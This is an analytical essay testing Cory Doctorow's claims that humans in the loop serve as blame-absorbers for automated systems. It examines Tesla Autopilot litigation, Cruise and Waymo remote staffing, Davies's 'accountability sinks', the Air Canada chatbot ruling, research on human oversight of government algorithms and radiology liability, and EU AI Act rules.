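The driving-instructor comparison fits Tesla's Autopilot better than the robotaxis Doctorow applies it to. Autopilot is driver-assistance software that steers and brakes, but a human driver must supervise it and remains responsible. Doctorow built his argument on other cases, so Autopilot is a useful test of it.

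Elish had already noticed Tesla's mixed messages in 2015, when Elon Musk said that the system was almost good enough for drivers to take their hands off the wheel, but that they must keep them on it. Tesla had proposed that drivers approve each automatic lane change by using the turn signal, which would leave the driver formally responsible for a manoeuvre the car had chosen.

In April 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed a long investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after reviewing 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. The agency concluded that Tesla did too little to keep drivers engaged, given that the system let them do so little. Tesla had recalled about two million cars the previous December to add more warnings. These findings support Doctorow's claim that people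 supervise badly, and put part of the responsibility on the company that designed the supervision.

Members of the public seem inclined to blame the driver even without a company encouraging them. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues gave people hypothetical cases in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. Participants put more blame on whichever of the two had made a mistake, but when both had, they blamed the machine less than they otherwise would. This is good evidence for Elish's effect and shows that it can occur without anyone planning it. The researchers worried that juries would therefore be too lenient on the makers of faulty systems.

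A Florida jury has since made that judgment in a real case, *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with the plaintiffs before the trial. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame, pointing out that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control.

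In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible (Insurance Journal, 2026). As the experiment would predict, it held both at fault and put most of the blame on the driver. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million out of $129 million, but the jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, so the company owed about three-quarters of the total.

The jurors knew far more than the participants in the experiment. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, they saw internal Tesla evidence and could compare the company's marketing with what Autopilot did. The judge later sanctioned Tesla because an independent researcher had recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Tesla may have been relying on its drivers to absorb the liability, but this jury made the company pay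 most of the cost.

The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. One brief supporting Tesla comes close to treating the driver as a crumple zone in law. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business group, argues that the punitive award has no legal basis and stresses that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Based on Tesla's $43 million share of the compensation, that limit would cut the punitive damages to about $128 million.

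The case is also unusual because it produced the first federal jury verdict on a fatal Autopilot crash, and Tesla had won two earlier jury trials over Autopilot crashes in California state courts, both in 2023. The company has since settled other suits, including one over a pedestrian killed by a car using its more advanced Full Self-Driving software (DaSilva, 2026, *Tesla Quietly Settles Suit Over Pedestrian Killed By FSD*). A settlement may cost the company a great deal, but it produces no public finding about who was at fault.

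Sometimes the driver is the cause. In another fatal crash, a Tesla drove into a family's home in Texas. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Blaming an operator is unfair only if the operator had too little control, which the presence of automation doesn't prove.

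### Cruise's 1.5 workers per car

Doctorow's own main example of automated driving is Cruise, which had 1.5 human monitors for every car. He called them "high-waged remote technicians" in *The real AI automation threat to workers* (January 2024).

The number comes from The New York Times' *G.M.'s Cruise Moved Fast in the Driverless Race. It Got Ugly* (2023). The Times reported that Cruise had a "vast operations staff", with 1.5 workers per vehicle, who stepped in every 2.5 to five miles. It did not say that all these workers were remote monitors, or that they were well paid. Cruise also had contractors who cleaned, charged and maintained its cars, according to The Robot Report, and "operations staff" could include such workers. But the Times's wording was easy to misread, and Doctorow wasn't the only one who did. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Could Cruise be the Theranos of AI?*, took it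 to mean 1.5 external operators per vehicle.

Cruise replied that it typically had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* quotes a spokesperson who said that assistants were in a session with a car 2% to 4% of the time and gave it directions rather than driving it. Cruise's staffing ratio amounts to no more than 0.07 assistants per car, less than a twentieth of Doctorow's figure. Cruise was probably counting only people on duty, and it takes about four full-time workers to fill one post around the clock, but the company would still have employed fewer than 0.3 assistants per car. Cruise was in serious trouble when it gave these numbers, but they are specific to remote assistants, and the Times's figure is not.

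How often the cars got help doesn't show that they were unsafe, either. *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* argues that these requests are not about safety and don't make the business unviable. A car that stops to ask about a blocked road isn't relying on a person to keep it from hitting someone.

The accident that led to Cruise's collapse shows how little its remote staff resembled driving instructors. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. Fortune (2024) describes hourly workers monitoring the fleet from cubicles in Arizona. They could not have prevented the collision, however alert they were. By the time three seconds of video reached their screens, the car had already misclassified the crash as a side collision and begun to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet.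 She survived.

Those workers did not become a crumple zone either. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of withholding footage of the dragging, and the chief executive resigned. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and paid a $500,000 fine. That December, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. The blame went to the company and its leaders, partly because there was no driver to blame and partly because of what they did after the dragging.

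### Nobody at the wheel

In April 2024 Doctorow called the difficulty of supervising a self-driving car "the fatal flaw in robo-taxi schemes". Google's engineers had recognised much the same difficulty years before. Elish writes that they decided they could not reasonably solve the "handoff problem", in which the car does all the driving except in the hardest situations, when a person must take over at once. So they aimed for a car that needed no human driver. That project became Waymo, which carries paying passengers with nobody behind the wheel.

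Waymo's cars, driving without a human at the wheel, had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than estimated for human drivers in the same cities, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, according to a 2025 study led by Kristofer Kusano. The researchers worked for Waymo, though they used crash reports that the company must file with the federal government. The study covered 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025. That is too few miles to conclude much about deaths, since Americans die on the road at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles.

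The study also avoids a problem that Elish raised about Google's earlier test cars. Google attributed all but one of the cars' accidents to human drivers, yet surprisingly many were rear-end collisions. Elish suggested that the cars may have driven more cautiously than the people behind them expected, in which case those people took the blame for a shared failure. The Waymo comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, so the company can't improve its results by blaming other drivers.

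Waymo still relies on remote staff to help its cars. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey in 2026, gives seven companies' answers to questions about these workers. They generally give advice when a car can't proceed or has low confidence about how to, and don't steer or brake, though Tesla said its staff could drive a car remotely at up to ten miles an hour. About half of Waymo's remote workers are overseas and need only a local driving licence. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in, so outsiders can't calculate how much labour the cars save.

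Doctorow was right that a person can't reliably supervise a car from moment to moment, but wrong that a robotaxi company has to depend on someone doing so. The flaw he identified therefore doesn't rule out robotaxis in general. He correctly predicted that Cruise would fail, but his explanation relied on a misreading of its staffing. Good crash figures don't show whether Waymo can recover what it has spent.

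Removing the driver makes it harder to blame an individual. When police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, there was no driver to ticket. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets officers issue a notice to the company instead. People injured by a robotaxi can sue the company, which can't blame an inattentive driver in its own car. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects even a person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how an authorised car drives itself.

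The remote worker could still become a moral crumple zone. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after a remote worker had given it incorrect information. The car followed a mistaken human, which is the opposite of automation bias. The office asks whether the worker had an American licence, but it also asks about the system: whether a slow connection had delayed the information, and why the car followed the advice. Waymo says its software can reject bad suggestions. That claim will make it harder for the company to put all the blame on the worker if advice like this ever leads to a death.

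## Accountability sinks: human review of automated decisions

In his 2024 book *The Unaccountability Machine*, Dan Davies, a former Bank of England economist, uses the term "accountability sinks" for arrangements in which nobody takes the blame. In an interview for Salon's *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), he defined one as a mechanism that produces a decision with "no identifiable human being as its owner". Accountability sinks differ from moral crumple zones, in which somebody takes the blame even though others deserve much of it.

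The blog post *O "accountability sink"* (2024) reproduces Davies's example of an airline that bumps a passenger to make room for someone with more frequent-flyer points. The gate attendant who breaks the news can't change the decision, and company policy prevents the passenger from speaking to anyone who can. The passenger can't really blame the attendant, and the managers who set the policy never have to deal with the complaint.

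Davies thinks this loss of feedback is the main harm. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes his "fundamental law of accountability", which is that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it.

Doctorow uses "accountability sink" for the person who gets blamed, such as the radiologist who signs the diagnosis. This is close to the opposite of the original meaning, a decision without an owner, and much closer to Elish's "moral crumple zone". His October 2024 post applies both terms to the same operators. The new meaning has spread to his audience. Blodgett (2026), who had heard Doctorow's Democracy Now! interview, explains an accountability sink in *The Reverse Centaur* as "the poor human who gets blamed" for an AI agent's mistakes.

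A moral crumple zone can be part of an accountability sink. If a hospital sacks a radiologist for missing a tumour, and the real problem was that the radiologist had 29 seconds per image, the complaint has gone to someone who had no say over the workload. The managers learn nothing, so the blamed radiologist has become part of a sink in Davies's sense. But blaming a worker doesn't prove that a sink exists. If the hospital also hires more radiologists, the feedback has reached the managers.

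Davies is also less hostile to sinks than Doctorow is. He told Salon that he spent about a year writing about how terrible managers were before realising that a modern economy can't run on personal decisions alone. People want a judge to follow written law rather than personal prejudice, although this makes the judge less answerable for the result. So the existence of a sink doesn't prove that anyone built it to avoid blame.

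Another of Davies's examples comes closer to a human in the loop. In 1999, workers at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport put 440 squirrels through a shredder because the animals had arrived without the right papers and the Dutch government had ordered their destruction. The airline, KLM, later called the employees' decision an "assessment mistake". *Accountability sinks*, by 250bpm, quotes Davies's reply that nobody can realistically follow orders 99% of the time and then act independently on the hundredth occasion. Doctorow describes a similar problem, with software in place of the rulebook.

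### Microsoft, the reading list and Air Canada

Davies's law suggests three questions about each of Doctorow's short cases: who made the decision, who got the blame, and who could have changed the system.

Microsoft's guide to Ottawa was one of several strange travel articles. Another told visitors to Anchorage that seafood is "basically any form of sea life regarded as food by humans". Microsoft blamed the Ottawa article on human error without saying who had made it. Doctorow took the company to mean that a person had been supervising an AI. But Microsoft also said that the article came from "algorithmic techniques" with human review, not from a large language model or AI system. If that is true, a reviewer still failed to catch an automated system's mistake, but the case is weak evidence about the kind of AI Doctorow has in mind.

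Only Microsoft could have changed how it produced these articles. Because the person who supposedly made the error remains anonymous, the case fits Davies's definition better than Elish's. Blaming that person was also a poor liability shield, since people ridiculed Microsoft.

Marco Buscaglia, the freelancer whose name was on the summer reading list, was a very visible culprit. He admitted using AI without checking the results and said he was embarrassed. King Features, the Hearst company that supplied the supplement to newspapers, said it had a strict policy against using AI to create content and that he had not disclosed using it. The company stopped working with him. Buscaglia could have looked up the titles, so he deserved some of the blame. But King Features decided how much work to give one person, and the newspapers printed the supplement without catching the errors.

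The AI policy complicates Doctorow's claim that the freelancer was paid to take the blame. If King Features didn't know he was using AI, it can't have hired him for that purpose. It may have set a workload that nobody could manage honestly and then not asked how he managed it. That would be negligent, and he would still get the blame, but King Features wouldn't have planned to make him a scapegoat.

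The software engineer Kyle Kingsbury makes Doctorow's claim more cautiously. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Kingsbury predicts that companies will employ some people as "meat shields", "though perhaps not explicitly", and that they may find it convenient to have subcontractors like Buscaglia to blame.

The Air Canada case had no human in the loop. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot said that passengers could apply for the discount after buying a ticket, but linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada refused to pay the difference. Doctorow describes such chatbots as "moral crumple-zones for furious customers", so here the machine absorbs the anger. He links the phrase to an experiment by Jess Hohenstein and Malte Jung on text conversations in which an AI suggested replies. When a conversation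 went badly, participants shifted some of the blame from the other person to the AI.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024), the airline told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It ruled that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

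Although the machine didn't protect the airline legally, it may still have done so in practice. Doctorow argues that hundreds or thousands of other passengers probably got false answers and never spent the months of complaining needed to recover their money. He has no figures for this, but he is right that few people will fight an airline over several hundred dollars. The ruling also doesn't bind other courts. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes a related effect, in which calling a system autonomous seems to explain a failure without naming anyone responsible.

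### Green's evidence on government algorithms

Doctorow's case against human review in government rests mostly on Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which a law journal published in 2022. Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms:

| What the policy does | Number |
|---|---|
| Restricts decisions made "solely" by an algorithm | 20 |
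| Stresses that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm | 14 |
| Requires "meaningful" human input | 7 |

All of these policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively. An agency can get around a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by adding an official who approves everything. Giving officials discretion helps only if they can tell when the algorithm is wrong, and Green cites experiments in which people could not. Requiring "meaningful" review sounds stricter, but explaining the algorithm's reasoning to reviewers doesn't reliably help and can make them trust it more.

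Officials who override an algorithm may make outcomes less fair. The economist Alex Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where the state had introduced risk scores with recommendations. Judges were more likely to reject a recommendation of leniency for a Black defendant than for a white defendant with a similar score.

Green's other criticism is political. He thinks the promise of human oversight creates a "false sense of security", so governments adopt algorithms that the public would otherwise reject. Vendors and agencies can advertise the algorithm as better than human judgment, then blame the human when it fails. One of his examples is from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after facial recognition software matched his old driving licence photo to a shoplifter. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work. The detectives had done little to check the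 match, but the department had let them use it that way. The city still paid Williams $300,000 in 2024 and agreed to stop arresting people based on a facial recognition match alone.

### How accurately Doctorow reports it

Doctorow gets Green's main argument right but is careless with some of the details. He lists four kinds of policy where Green has three, because he treats the power to override as a separate kind, but this matters little. His claim that London police officers judged facial recognition to be "300% better than its actual performance" is more misleading.

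The figure comes from Fussey and Murray's *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019). They observed six deployments of cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a watch list. The system produced 42 matches that they could analyse. Officers rejected 16 and tried to stop the people in the other 26, but lost four of them in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, the system had correctly identified eight and misidentified 14.

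Only 19% of the matches were verifiably correct, whereas officers found 62% credible enough to act on. Fussey and Murray (2023) conclude in *Policing Uses of Live Facial Recognition in the United Kingdom* that officers "overwhelmingly overestimated the credibility of the system". But 62% is about 225% higher than 19%, not 300%. More importantly, an officer who stops someone to check their identity has decided only that the match is worth checking, so neither percentage measures how accurate the officers thought the system was.

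The officers' review also did some good. Nobody confirmed that the 16 rejected matches were wrong, but if they were, the officers spared 16 people a police stop and filtered out about half of the false matches. Fourteen wrongful stops out of 22 is still a bad record, and Fussey and Murray are right to describe a "presumption to intervene", but these officers did not approve every match.

Doctorow also applies Green's evidence on biased overrides to parents who may lose their children, writing that a judge is more likely to override the algorithm for a white parent than for a Black one. Green's evidence comes from criminal courts, and research on child protection suggests the opposite. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues studied four years of decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners use a risk score to help decide whether to investigate a family. The screeners reduced the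 gap between the shares of Black and white children selected for investigation to nine percentage points, from the 20 that the algorithm alone would have produced.

Screeners in the same county also caught some of the algorithm's errors. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a period when a technical fault made the system display some wrong scores, and found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. The screeners had information about the family that didn't depend on the score, which probably explains why they did better than people who see only a recommendation. They were deciding whether to investigate, not whether to remove a child, so the findings don't directly refute Doctorow's example. But unlike his example, the findings are evidence from real child protection work.

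Doctorow also leaves out Green's remedy, which is to make institutions prove that their safeguards work. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes is effective. The public would then have to review and approve that justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

This would put the burden on people who can change the system, as Davies's law requires. It also assumes that some forms of oversight could pass the test, whereas Doctorow says the theories behind human oversight "have been tested, and they are wrong". The public review is the weak point, because citizens and councillors may lack both the time and the expertise to question an agency's evidence. If so, they would approve algorithms much as an overworked official approves recommendations.

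### Whether blaming the reviewer works in law

Doctorow predicts that if an AI misses a tumour, the radiologist who signed the diagnosis will take the blame. In a 2025 study in the journal NEJM AI, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how jurors might react. In the study, 1,334 American adults read about a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Some read that the radiologist had used no AI, some that the AI had missed the problem too, and some that the AI had found it. The table shows the share of each group that sided with the patient.

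| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it, radiologist did not | 72.9% | 78.7% |

When the AI also missed the problem, participants blamed the radiologist about as often as when there was no AI. This supports Doctorow's prediction, because the software's failure did little to excuse the radiologist who signed off.

The effect was larger when radiologists disagreed with an AI that turned out to be right. Radiologists who expect juries to react this way have a reason to accept the AI's findings even when they doubt them, because rejecting a correct warning is much riskier for them, and so fear of blame could make human review worse. The participants read short descriptions and didn't deliberate as a jury. The study also didn't measure how much they blamed the hospital or the software company, so it can't show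 whether the radiologist shields either of them from blame.

Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, so a radiologist on a hospital's payroll often won't shield the hospital in court. A contractor may be a better shield, and so may an employee of the customer if a software company is trying to avoid blame. The philosopher David Danks says in the University of Virginia's *Who's responsible when AI makes mistakes?* that he sees signs of a future in which radiologists must sign off on every AI diagnosis without the time to question it. Green made a similar point about Google's decisions to ban Gmail accounts, saying that the human overseers have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

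In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that software at the American health insurer Cigna flagged claims whose diagnosis wasn't on the insurer's list of approved reasons for a test or treatment, and that Cigna's doctors then rejected them in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the system was simple sorting technology rather than AI, that it sped up payments, and that patients had already had their treatment.

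Nobody can review a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, so this is much better evidence of a sham check than Doctorow's invented sales call. Cigna designed the process and could see how quickly its doctors worked. The case also shows that a human in the loop can be an empty formality without being a scapegoat, because the doctors weren't there mainly to take the blame. Many states require a doctor to be involved in rejecting a claim on medical grounds, and the doctors' approval let Cigna say that one had been. When the story came out, patients sued the company.

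### Other jobs for a human in the loop

The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and W. Nicholson Price II argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that catching errors is only one of several reasons to involve a person. A person can also explain and justify a decision, treat the people it affects with dignity, help them deal with the system, or slow the process down. Someone who has lost a benefit may reasonably want to put their case to a human official, even one who seldom finds a mistake in the algorithm's calculations.

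This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from the evidence on automation bias that human involvement is pointless. It doesn't help in cases like Cigna's, where patients never spoke to the doctor and the doctor had no time to form a view. An appeal also needs an official with the power to change the result, which Davies's gate attendant lacked.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price also recognize the purpose Doctorow describes. Their list of roles includes accountability, meaning that a person can be there so that someone is liable. They want lawmakers to specify the person's role and provide what it requires, because someone who is good at one role may be bad at another. An official who listens patiently to appeals, for example, may miss a rare software error.

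### Current policy

The European Union has tried to address some of these problems with a data protection law that gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The ruling makes it harder to avoid the law by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests.

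Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including many that governments use in policing and welfare. Developers must design them so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Under the article, reviewers must be aware of automation bias, though awareness may not be enough, since bad advice from an AI misled even doctors who had taken a course on it. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can exempt the police, who are the main users, and border authorities.

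Article 14 of the Act was originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027 for uses such as policing and welfare, and as late as August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in US government, appearing in both the White House's national policy framework and new state bills. Britain's government has made a broader commitment. In a November 2026 statement from the UK Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. A government could keep this control by deciding which systems to allow and when to switch them off, without asking an official to approve each decision. If it relies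 on officials to approve decisions, Green's test still applies, and before adopting the system it should have evidence that they catch the system's mistakes.
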